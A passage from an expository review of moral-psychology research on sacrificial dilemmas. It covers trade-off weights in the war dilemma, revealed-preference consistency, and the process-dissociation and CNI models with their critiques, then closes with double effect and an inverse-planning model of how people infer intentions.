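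$$v\approx\sqrt{\alpha c}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

Because of the square roots, each additional life saved in a group adds less than the one before, so a balance between the groups can score higher than either extreme. The last two columns of the table show what the fitted formula implies.

| Story | Weight on civilians ($\alpha$) | Soldiers saved at 1.5 per civilian | Soldiers saved at 7 per civilian |
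|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 61% | 88% |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 49% | 81% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 26% | 58% |

At a weight of 0.61, the number of additional soldiers that one more civilian is worth depends on how many of each have been spared. It is about 1.25 when equal numbers have been spared and about 2.5 when four times as many soldiers as civilians have been spared.

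These weights describe an average, which would look like a compromise even if half the participants had spared every civilian and the other half had minimised deaths. Most participants did compromise, but the weight of 0.61 does not describe the 21% who always chose the same extreme.

### Testing whether the answers fit together

Guzmán and colleagues also checked each person's answers for contradictions, using a standard from economics called the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. A person violates it if some of her choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks outcome A at least as high as outcome B, but another choice shows that she ranks B above A.

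Suppose a participant answers two scenarios as follows, with all numbers in millions.

| Scenario | What she chooses | What she could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 soldiers and 2 civilians at stake | Spare 1 civilian, save 3 soldiers | Spare 0 civilians, save 6 soldiers |
| 5 soldiers and 4 civilians at stake | Spare 0 civilians, save 5 soldiers | Spare 1 civilian, save 3.75 soldiers |

In the first scenario she rejects an outcome that spares no civilians and saves six million soldiers. That outcome is better than the one she chooses in the second scenario, which spares no civilians and saves only five million soldiers. So she ranks her first choice above her second. In the second scenario she rejects an outcome that is better than her first choice, because it spares as many civilians and saves more soldiers. So she also ranks her second choice above her first, which is a contradiction.

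Across 21 scenarios, a person can commit up to 152 such violations. To see how many to expect from people who don't weigh lives consistently, Guzmán and colleagues simulated several kinds of respondent. One kind answers at random. Another draws each answer from those that real participants gave to the same scenario, so it responds to the numbers as they did on average, but its answers have no connection to one another. A third is perfectly consistent except for one random answer. The last wants only extremes and compromises by accident, as often as the participants did. These are the results for the baseline story:

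| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: unconnected answers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: accidental compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

The figures for all participants overstate how consistent people were, because they include people who always gave the same extreme answer and so could not contradict themselves. The important figures are those for people who compromised, which are still better than those for any simulated group.

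Most participants were also consistent between the two stories. It would be odd to let more civilians die when they opposed the war than when they supported it, or more soldiers die when they were conscripts than when they had volunteered. Sixty-nine percent of participants avoided this in all 21 scenarios, compared with less than 1% of simulated respondents whose answers were unconnected.

### Rules that pass the test

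Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious *moral trade-off system* that assigns every outcome a level of rightness and selects the available one with the highest level. They argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that conscious reasoning couldn't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons.

But passing the test does not show that someone is weighing lives. A person who always spares every civilian passes with no violations. As Guzmán and colleagues point out, a system that gives soldiers no weight would produce these answers. So would an absolute constraint against bombing civilians, a strict priority for civilians, or a constant weight that makes each civilian worth more than seven soldiers. Someone who kills no civilians below a ratio threshold of four and all of them above it also passes.

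Some inflexible rules even produce compromises that pass. Imagine a participant who thinks that country A must never kill more than one million civilians, however many soldiers that would save. If four million civilians are at stake, he has A kill one million and stop. Let $C$ be the number of civilians at stake, $r$ the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed and $k$ the number of civilians killed, with both counts in millions. Now suppose someone else maximises $c+\ln s$, which equals

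$$C-k+\ln(rk)$$

This is highest at $k=1$ for any $r$ and $C$. The two people make the same choices, so his choices must satisfy the axiom too. Yet he has a limit that no benefit can override, and he has to remember only one number.

Few participants can have followed exactly this rule, because it makes the share of soldiers saved depend on how many civilians are at stake. The average share instead depended mainly on the number of soldiers saved per civilian. But the example shows that someone can make consistent compromises and still keep to a strict limit. The axiom establishes that some formula reproduces a person's choices, but she may not have used one to make them.

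Consistency within one task may also not extend to another. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people in which the ranking of two actions could reverse when the researchers changed how they asked for a judgment. Such reversals don't refute Guzmán and colleagues, who say that the mind builds a new ranking for each situation. But if it does, we can learn little from the war dilemma about the weights people would use elsewhere.

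### Greene's objection

Greene answered in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny…* (2023), that his theory allows people to make compromise judgments and respond to the numbers at stake. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he cited his later work with Amitai Shenhav on how people integrate emotional reactions with assessments of consequences.

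Cosmides and colleagues replied that this missed their main point. The puzzle was how people could make many compromises without contradicting themselves, and people can respond to the numbers and still contradict themselves. The later work tested only how acceptable people found extreme options, so it doesn't predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice. Greene had originally distinguished the alarm from "currency" emotions, which people can weigh against other values and which a compromise seems to require.

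Cosmides and colleagues are more convincing on non-negotiability. If the alarm is one input to an overall judgment, people can weigh it, and the theory no longer predicts that they will treat it as an absolute demand. But their claim that no version of the theory could explain consistent compromises is too strong. Someone who reasoned their way to a simple limit, like one million civilians, could compromise consistently without a special system for trade-offs.

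Other evidence has weakened the idea that people first refuse the sacrifice and then correct themselves by reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, review an experiment by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys in which people gave an immediate answer to a dilemma and then a considered one. They favoured the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases and switched from refusing to accepting it in only about 11%.

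Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepts that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still sees strong evidence, mainly from patients with brain damage, that separate emotional and rational processes conflict. He concludes that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision". This leaves open whether the emotional process produces demands or only adds weight to one side.

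### Predicting choices from separately measured values

Guzmán and colleagues inferred weights from the same choices that the weights were supposed to explain. According to Engelmann and Waldmann, Dale Cohen and Minwoo Ahn instead began their 2016 study by asking people how much they personally valued various items, including groups of people. They then used these values to predict which group people would save in other decisions and how quickly they would decide, with faster answers expected when the values were further apart. The number of people in a group had only a small effect on its value.

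Cohen and others developed this idea into *Psychological Value Theory*. Its values come from American students, who compared each kind of person with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The theory treats a decision as a random walk between two boundaries, one for each option. If two people's values differ clearly, the walk usually moves directly to the boundary that saves the more valued person. If the values overlap, the walk takes longer and more often ends at the other boundary.

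*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* used the American values to predict the decisions of British and Chinese students. Participants could save one person, such as a nun, only by causing the death of another, such as a soldier. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in average choices and response times among British students who chose between individuals. When the dilemmas involved groups of different sizes, it accounted for 91% among British students and 93% among Chinese students.

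To fit the Chinese answers, the researchers had to start the walk 57% of the way from the midpoint to the "do nothing" boundary, compared with only 10% and 4% in the two British experiments. A bias towards inaction makes people refuse sacrifices more often, but a large enough difference in value will usually overcome it, so in that respect it works like a finite weight against acting.

The groups contained one person, three to nine people, or about fifty. Differences in group size explained 34% of the variation in British choices and 31% in Chinese choices, but almost none of the variation in response times. Values explained 87% of the variation in choices in both countries. The researchers conclude that group size matters only through its modest effect on value.

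This appears to conflict with the ratio experiments, where the number of people saved mattered a great deal. One reason may be that the people here ranged from terrorists to orphans, so group size explained less of the variation in choices, whereas the people at risk in Harry's dilemma were anonymous. Group size was also measured poorly, as the difference between the two groups. A choice between one person and five has the same difference as one between 48 and 52 but a very different ratio, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that the ratio matters more.

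Predicting choices from values measured in advance is better evidence for weighing than fitting weights afterwards, because the researchers could not adjust the values to suit the choices. However, they treated disagreement between the Americans as if it were uncertainty within each person, and they predicted averages, so a few people with strict rules could go unnoticed.

The method might even have excluded people who refuse on principle to kill anybody. Such people would always do nothing, so they would save the more valued side about half the time. The researchers removed anyone who saved that side no more often than chance, assuming they weren't paying attention. This criterion removed only six of 144 participants, so probably few of them held this principle. But someone who objects only to killing the innocent could have stayed in the sample, because she would let a terrorist die to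 save a nun.

Engelmann and Waldmann raise a different problem, which is that these values are assigned to people rather than to what happens to them. Each of their 450 participants read one story about an action that helped some people, animals or plants but killed ten others. In one story, a prime minister redirects a river towards one tribe, and ten members of another die of thirst. Across the stories, participants found the action much more justified when it saved the beneficiaries from dying than when it only improved their condition, although the beneficiaries have the same value in both cases. A weighted model can accommodate this result by assigning values to changes in people's condition, as Engelmann and Waldmann propose.

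### Spreading the harm

People may also compromise because they don't want one group to bear all the harm. In *Sequential decision-making impacts moral judgment* (2022), Bostyn and Roets studied dilemmas that repeatedly affect the same people, in five studies with 1,890 participants. They found that making decisions in sequence changed people's judgments. Participants wanted to avoid and minimise harm, but also to spread it across all the possible targets.

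Suppose a machine is about to give three people a painful shock, and someone can redirect the shock to a fourth person. If this happens four times, she could redirect it every time to minimise the number of shocks, or never, to avoid harming the fourth person herself. If she redirects it twice, each of the four people receives two shocks. As in the real shock experiment, a model that treats each decision separately would classify her switching as noise.

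The war dilemma lets people spread harm within a single answer. A participant who wanted both groups to share the burden might kill half of the civilians and save half of the soldiers. Her choices would maximise $c\times s$ and so satisfy the axiom, even though she never considered how much a civilian is worth. Such concerns may be common. Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, found that people deciding about members of arbitrary groups were more likely to favour equality than the greatest total benefit.

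Splitting the harm in half cannot explain all the compromises, because the average share of soldiers saved rose with the number saved per civilian. Some participants may have split the harm while others weighed lives, or the same people may have done both. To tell these motives apart, researchers could tell some participants that a famine earlier in the war had already killed two million civilians. People who want to spread harm should then spare more of the remaining civilians, while people who weigh only the lives still at stake should answer as they would have without the famine.

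## Separating norms from consequences by comparing matched dilemmas

Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be following a norm against killing, may care little about how many people die, or may prefer to do nothing in any situation. The standard dilemma can't separate these explanations, because the norm and a preference for doing nothing both lead to refusal, and because researchers rarely ask what she would say if the killing did no good.

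Accepting the sacrifice is just as ambiguous. People who score high on measures of psychopathy, a set of callous and antisocial traits, accept more sacrifices than other people. Gawronski, Ng and Dale point out in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that this is much more likely to be because they don't object to causing harm than because they are unusually concerned about the greater good.

### Process dissociation

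Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, borrowed *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. They gave participants ten dilemmas in two versions each. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, reprint one about a driver who can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old lady. In the matched version, a group of children replaces the old lady, so swerving does harm and also makes the outcome worse.

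The method assumes that the outcome decides a person's answer with probability $U$. When it doesn't, an aversion to doing harm decides the answer with probability $D$. If neither does, she accepts the harm. Her chances of rejecting it are therefore

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm makes the outcome worse})=U+(1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm makes the outcome better})=(1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$. If a person rejects harm 80% of the time when it makes the outcome worse and 50% of the time when it makes the outcome better, then $U=0.80-0.50=0.30$ and $D=0.50/0.70=0.71$.

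| Rejects harm that makes the outcome worse | Rejects harm that makes the outcome better | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |

These three people would look identical in a study that used only standard dilemmas. The person in the last row has a $D$ of 1 and still accepts half the sacrifices, because $D$ applies only when the outcome hasn't already determined the answer.

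Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* used this method to trace the link between antisocial traits and sacrifice to a lower $D$, not a higher $U$. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with about 6,100 participants. Women scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than men on $D$, but the difference on $U$ was only 0.10.

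However, a person who always does nothing rejects harm in both versions, so she gets a $U$ of 0 and a $D$ of 1, the same scores as someone who is firmly opposed to causing harm.

### Adding versions in which the norm favours acting

In 2017, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the *CNI model* in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* to separate norms from inaction. The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a surgeon could end a comatose patient's life support and give his organs to five accident victims. In two of the versions, a colleague is about to do this and the surgeon could stop him. The last column shows how many of the 197 participants in one study called the surgeon's action acceptable.

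| The surgeon's possible action | Without the organs, the five will | Norm favours | Better outcome comes from | Call the action acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the organs | Die | Not acting | Acting | 18.3% |
| Take the organs | Have health problems | Not acting | Not acting | 12.7% |
| Stop the colleague | Die | Acting | Not acting | 74.4% |
| Stop the colleague | Have health problems | Acting | Acting | 82.2% |

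The model describes each answer as a path through a branching tree. With probability $C$, the answer follows the better outcome. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability $N$. If it follows neither, the person favours inaction with probability $I$ and action with probability $1-I$. Writing $b=(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ for the chance of reaching the last of these branches, the probabilities of favouring action in the four rows are

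$$C+b,\qquad b,\qquad (1-C)N+b,\qquad C+(1-C)N+b$$

The first two rows differ by $C$, and so do the last two. In the transplant story these differences are 5.6 and 7.8 percentage points, so $C$ is about 0.07. Changing whether the norm forbids or requires the action, with the better option unchanged, changes the probability by $(1-C)N$. This change is about 63 points, so $N$ is about 0.67. The remaining answers give an $I$ of about 0.60, where 0.5 would mean no preference between acting and not acting. This preference is broader than the swerving penalty in Moral Machine models because it covers every kind of action in the stories.

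Researchers normally fit one set of values to all six stories, so the resulting $N$ averages over very different reactions. The same calculation for the same participants gives an $N$ of about 0.38 for a story about torturing a suspect and 0.04 for one about paying a ransom.

### What the model found

The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* covers many studies that use this model. The table shows the estimates from the eight original comparisons, two on each question, as reported in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020).

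| Comparison | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men → women | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 |
| Men → women, second study | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.53 |
| Low → high mental load | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Low → high mental load, second study | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| "Is it acceptable?" → "Would you do it?" | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.61 |
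| The same wordings, second study | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Low → high psychopathy | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Low → high psychopathy, second study | 0.27 → 0.13 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.53 |

The psychopathy results show why the extra versions are useful. In the second study, outcomes affected the answers of people who scored high on psychopathy about half as much as those of people who scored low. But a researcher with only the standard versions might call the high scorers more utilitarian, because their fitted acceptance rate for those sacrifices was 54%, compared with 46% for low scorers.

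In the first study on wording, people asked what they would do followed the norm somewhat less and favoured inaction more. A standard dilemma would have hidden these effects because they nearly cancel out. The model predicts that 45% would favour a standard sacrifice under either wording.

The results on mental load are harder to interpret. Conway and Gawronski had found that load lowered $U$ and left $D$ unchanged, as dual-process theory predicts. In the CNI studies, the only clear effect of load was an increase in $I$, perhaps because people avoid acting when they can't think a decision through. But this doesn't easily explain the earlier drop in $U$. According to the CNI equations, $U$ should equal $C$, and $D$ should equal $N+(1-N)I$, so a stronger preference for inaction would raise $D$ and leave $U$ unchanged. The estimate of $C$ fell slightly under load in both CNI studies, though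 not significantly, so a small effect on sensitivity to outcomes remains possible.

More recently, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked people to think about reasons for their choices and found that this made them more sensitive to norms. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* notes that the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about.

### Whose norm, and whose better outcome?

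The model relies on the researchers' judgment of which option the norm favours and which has the better outcome. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argued that many participants disagree with those judgments. In the ransom story, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless his government pays a million dollars, which they will spend on weapons that will kill many people. The researchers treated paying as what the norm requires. But someone who refuses to pay may be following a rule against giving in to kidnappers, and the model would still count her answer as a response to consequences.

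Baron and Goodwin were especially suspicious of answers that went against both the norm and the better outcome. In one of the original studies, these "perverse" answers made up about 30% of responses to the versions in which the norm and the outcome favoured the same option. They matter because the model uses them to estimate the preference for action or inaction.

To find out where such answers come from, Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what someone should do in each dilemma, which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either option. For two of the original stories, 26% to 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' definitions, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the participants' own.

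This shows considerable disagreement about the stories, but the second set of figures probably makes people look too consistent. Participants classified the options after choosing, so they could adjust their classifications to fit their choices. Baron and Goodwin found signs of this in a second experiment, where people tended to think that the norm and the better outcome favoured the same option, even in dilemmas designed to set them against each other. Participants who answered quickly also gave more perverse answers, so some of these were probably careless.

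Gawronski and colleagues replied that $N$ describes a pattern of answers, whether or not people consciously think about norms. The model had fitted the data adequately in 21 of their 23 published studies. They also checked each story separately and found that changing the norm in the ransom story made no significant difference in six of the eight original studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They advised researchers to drop this story, but when they dropped it themselves, 23 of their 24 comparisons gave the same result as before.

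That is a good answer to the worry that one bad story produced the findings, but a weaker one to the worry about meaning, since $N$ can be well above zero even if a sizeable minority sees a different norm or none at all. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a rejoinder also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, add that a model can fit well and still give misleading estimates if most of the stories have the same flaw.

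Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suspected that the model was wrong to use a single $N$ for different kinds of norms. A norm against killing a patient seems stronger than one that requires stopping a colleague from killing him. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, they let 486 people skip some dilemmas, which gave them enough information to estimate $N$ separately for the two norms. Contrary to what they suspected, $N$ was 0.16 higher when the norm required stopping someone else, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.27. $C$ also varied between versions, and a model that allowed these differences predicted the answers better.

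Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggested in advance that asking about stopping an action might lead people to think something is wrong with it. The word "acceptable" may also contribute, because someone who thinks the surgeon is allowed to stop his colleague, but doesn't have to, will call stopping him acceptable. Her answer then counts as following a norm that requires the surgeon to stop him.

### Inaction and the order of the tree

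Baron and Goodwin's most basic objection is that a preference for inaction can itself be a moral rule. "First, do no harm" forbids harmful acts, even to prevent greater harm. Gawronski and colleagues accepted that such a rule could be reflected in $I$, and that calling only $N$ "sensitivity to moral norms" was potentially misleading.

The model can miss a side constraint. Suppose a surgeon would never kill a patient for any benefit, but thinks his colleagues are responsible for what they do. He says he would neither take a patient's organs nor stop a colleague from taking them, however many lives are at stake. In the model, his $N$ is 0 and his $I$ is 1, although he has an absolute constraint against killing. To get a high $N$, he would also have to prevent killings by others, which Nozick's side constraints do not require.

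The order of the steps in the tree is also arbitrary. The CNI model puts outcomes first, but a tree that puts norms first fits any set of answers equally well and gives different values of $C$ and $N$. When Gawronski and colleagues reversed the order, 21 of their 24 comparisons led to the same statistical conclusion, and none of the differences between groups changed direction.

The relative sizes of the differences did change, however. In the second study of men and women, women scored 0.07 higher than men on $C$ and 0.14 higher on $N$ in the original order. With norms first, they scored 0.12 higher on $C$ and 0.09 higher on $N$. Women were more sensitive than men to both outcomes and norms in this study, but which difference was larger depends on the arbitrary choice of order.

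The problem gets worse when the dilemmas are clear. In their 2021 paper, Baron and Goodwin asked 118 people to choose between a cancer test that a health provider could give to all its members, saving 1,000 lives, and one it could give to only half of them, saving 1,100. The norm is equal treatment, and it applies in the same way whichever test is already planned. When they switched the numbers so that the equal option also saved more lives, almost everyone chose it. Across this story and a similar one about vaccines, fewer than 3% of answers in such versions were perverse, meaning that they went against both the norm and the better outcome.

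If outcomes come first in the tree, the answers about cancer tests give a $C$ of about 0.40 and an $N$ of about 0.92. If norms come first, $C$ is about 0.89 and $N$ about 0.55. There are hardly any perverse answers, so the data mostly show how often people choose equality over extra lives, and the order of the tree determines how that single rate is converted into values for $C$ and $N$.

### What the same $N$ can hide

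Like an AMCE, a group's $N$ doesn't show whether some members always follow the norm or all of them sometimes do. The original 24 dilemmas are too few for fitting the model reliably to individuals. A later set of 48 makes this possible, although the estimates of $I$ remain unreliable. When Gawronski and colleagues calculated the parameters separately from each half of the dilemmas, reliability was about 0.65 for $C$ and $N$ but only 0.35 for $I$.

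Even a perfect estimate for one person wouldn't show what kind of norm she has. Suppose killing one person would save five people in three of the stories and several hundred in the other three. Someone with an absolute constraint refuses every time, and if she also stops colleagues every time, she has a $C$ of 0 and an $N$ of 1. Someone with a threshold of fifty lives refuses in the first three stories and accepts in the others. If she applies the same threshold when deciding whether to stop a colleague, she has a $C$ of 0.5 and an $N$ of 1. A person who counts each killing as fifty deaths, whoever commits it, gets the same scores as the person with the threshold.

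$C$ separates the first person from the other two, but it can't identify a threshold either. Someone who would never kill patients for their organs, but doesn't object to vaccines with deadly side effects, might also accept half of the sacrifices and score 0.5.

Under the tree's assumptions, either the outcome or the norm fully decides each answer, and people never balance the two. Baron and Goodwin say this would fit a person with an absolute norm, who could stop reading once she learned that the action was a killing. They think such people are rare, and favour a random-walk model like the one in Psychological Value Theory, in which reasons on both sides affect the answer. But responses to the four versions can't show which account is right, because each story offers only two levels of benefit.

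## Inferring intention: means, side effects and permissibility

A person who would never kill a patient for his organs may still approve of a vaccine with deadly side effects. She may be applying one principle to both cases, the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect where it would not be permissible to cause it as a means. In the CNI model, however, she seems to follow the norm in the first case and the outcome in the second.

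The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence if one intends only to save one's own life. Later Catholic writers set out four conditions. An act with a good effect and a bad one is permissible if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent;
2. the agent intends only the good effect;
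3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

In the standard illustration, one bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby, and another attacks civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Even if both kill the same number of civilians, the doctrine permits only the first attack. A weighted model whose features describe only outcomes gives both attacks the same total, so it must give them the same verdict. This difficulty did not arise in the Moral Machine because none of its dilemmas involved using a victim as a means.

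In the traditional version of the doctrine of double effect, all four conditions must hold, so intending harm is ruled out however many lives are at stake. A weaker version requires only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect, which makes intention a large weight in the trade-off rather than an absolute constraint.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the doctrine permits turning the trolley at the switch. Anscombe, who held the absolute version, denied that it does. Thomson, who did not rely on the doctrine, gave up her earlier view in 2008 and argued that the bystander should not turn the trolley.

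### An unconscious moral grammar

English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that moral judgment works similarly. In his view, people unconsciously analyse the causes and intentions behind an action, then apply principles such as double effect, which may be innate. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) quotes his version of double effect, which applies to normally prohibited acts such as battery and homicide. Such an act may be permissible if the agent does not directly intend it, the good effects outweigh the bad and there is no morally better alternative.

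In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) tested this idea on about 5,000 visitors to a website. They found that 89% thought it permissible to turn a train onto one person to save five, while 11% thought it permissible to shove a man in front of it. But the two cases differ in several respects, including whether the agent touches the victim.

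A second pair of cases differed only in the role of the victim. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a loop leading back to the five people. On Ned's loop, a heavy man's body will stop the train. On Oscar's loop, a heavy object will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Among people who saw only one of these cases, or saw it first, 56% thought Ned's action was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was.

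Most people could not explain why they had judged two cases differently. Among those who accepted the switch but not the shove, only 30% named any factual difference between the cases, excluding answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story. For Ned and Oscar, 3 out of 23 did. This supports Mikhail's claim that the distinction works unconsciously. But people may be equally unable to report the weights they give to different considerations, so it doesn't show that the distinction works as a rule.

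It is also unclear how many people make the distinction. Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues also contacted people who had seen only one case, about 20 weeks later on average, and 33% of the 207 who replied accepted Oscar's action but not Ned's. That figure is probably too high for visitors in general, because the researchers contacted only people whose first answer fitted the pattern. Some of the 33% may have changed their minds between answers, and the researchers could not count people who would have changed in the opposite direction because they had not contacted them.

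### Working out what an agent intends

Applying the doctrine requires a way to tell intended effects from side effects. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed one in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). It is based on *inverse planning*, which means inferring an agent's beliefs, desires or intentions by asking which of them would make the observed action a sensible plan.

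They draw the decision as an *influence diagram*, a network of boxes and arrows. Some boxes stand for the agent's decisions, such as whether to throw the switch. Others stand for facts about the world, such as which track the trolley takes, whom it hits and who dies. A third kind records how much the agent values each result. The arrows show what affects what. The agent chooses the plan $\sigma^*$ with the highest expected utility:

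$$\sigma^*=\arg\max_\sigma EU(\sigma)$$

At the switch, suppose that saving the five is worth 5 to the agent and killing the one costs her 1. The best plan is then to throw the switch. Its foreseen results include both the survival of the five and the death of the one. To find out which of these she intends, one removes part of the diagram and works out the best plan again. She intends a set of results $I$ if removing it changes her plan,

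$$\sigma^*_{\setminus I}\neq\sigma^*$$

and if removing any smaller part of the set would not.

The agent would still throw the switch if doing so did not kill the man on the side track, so his death is a side effect. She would have no reason to throw it if the five people were not there, so she intends to save them.

In Ned's loop, by contrast, the trolley carries on to the five if it does not hit the man, and throwing the switch achieves nothing. By this definition, Ned therefore intends to hit him. He does not intend to kill him, because the trolley would stop even if the man survived. The same is true of someone who pushes a man off the footbridge, because she needs his body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die.

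The diagram can also include later decisions. Imagine one person on the main track, five on a side track, and an empty track branching off the side track before it reaches the five. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, and throwing a second diverts it onto the empty track. An agent who plans to throw both switches will save everybody, even though the first action looks terrible on its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to find that first action permissible, although they did not test this case.

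### From intention to permissibility

An observer usually doesn't know what the agent wants, so the model starts with a prior over possible desires and norms. It then uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(I,D,N\mid A)\propto P(A\mid I)\,P(I\mid D,N)\,P(D,N)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $I$ the intention, $D$ the agent's desires and $N$ the norms she follows. In practice, a computer draws desires and norms at random, finds the best plan for each draw and keeps the draws whose plan matches the action. The share of the kept draws in which the agent intends harm is the probability that she intended it.

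Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10% of agents want as many deaths as possible and the rest want as few as possible. Each kind makes the choice that fits its aim five times out of six. If an agent turns the trolley away from five people and onto one, the probability that she wanted more deaths is about 2%. If she turns it away from one person and onto five, the probability is about 36%.

The last step combines the inferred intention with the number of lives. With the fitted values, the probability that someone calls the action permissible is

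$$0.8\,f(1-h)+0.2\,g(\Delta)$$

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(x-0.7)}},\qquad g(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\Delta}}$$

where $h$ is the probability that the agent intended harm and $\Delta$ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The table applies this formula to the simplified example and to the footbridge, counting the trolley hitting the man as a harm.

| Action | Probability of intended harm | $f$ | $g$ | Probability of "permissible" |
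|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley onto one to save five | 2% | 0.875 | 0.769 | 0.85 |
| Turn the trolley onto five to save one | 36% | 0.401 | 0.231 | 0.37 |
| Push one man off the footbridge to save five | 100% | 0.007 | 0.769 | 0.16 |

Intention is therefore one graded input rather than a veto, since some people can still call an intended harm permissible. But $g$ cannot exceed 1, so even saving a million people would raise the figure for the footbridge only to 0.21. This ceiling on benefits makes the weighted sum behave much like a constraint for most people.

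That prediction fits poorly with the ratio experiments, in which 80% favoured Harry's plan to kill one bystander as a means of saving a hundred. The fitted values came from a study with at most five people on a track, so they are a weak guide to much larger numbers.

### The experiment with Hank and his brother

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk. In each story, a man named Hank threw a switch to turn a trolley onto a side track. The 11 versions had one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did so in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did so in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he thought all lives should count equally or only loved ones should count.

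The brother makes the inference harder because if Hank lets him die to save two strangers, Hank may value all lives equally, or he may have wanted his brother dead. The model allows for both possibilities. It also assigns a 55% chance that Hank follows a norm that puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

Participants found Hank's action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed his brother. They were most likely to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more lives than he took or when his brother was the victim. In every version, though, they were more likely to think he had acted to save people than to kill.

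The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers, or at 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. Four more numbers set the shape of the curves $f$ and $g$. The researchers also plotted predictions based on intention alone and on lives alone, but gave no measure of fit for either, so the correlation doesn't show how much intention improves the predictions.

A larger problem is that every version used an ordinary side track, where the victim's death is never a means. The versions differed in how likely it seemed that Hank wanted someone dead. The experiment is good evidence that people infer motives from actions and take them into account, but it does not test the doctrine of double effect. For that, the researchers relied on an earlier finding that people consider turning a trolley onto a loop less permissible than turning it onto a side track.

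The experiment also can't cleanly separate the formula's two inputs, because the numbers of people killed and saved affect both. Killing five people to save one has a worse outcome than doing nothing, and it is also evidence of a wish to kill.

Participants may even have reasoned in the opposite direction, from disapproval to intention. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. People might say that he intended the worker's death, but not say the same of a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people. Inverse planning offers a sensible explanation, since someone who kills a man for a flower probably has unusual desires. Researchers could test whether disapproval is influencing the answers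 by telling participants exactly what Hank wanted and seeing whether they still judge his intentions differently.

### How much harm as a means matters

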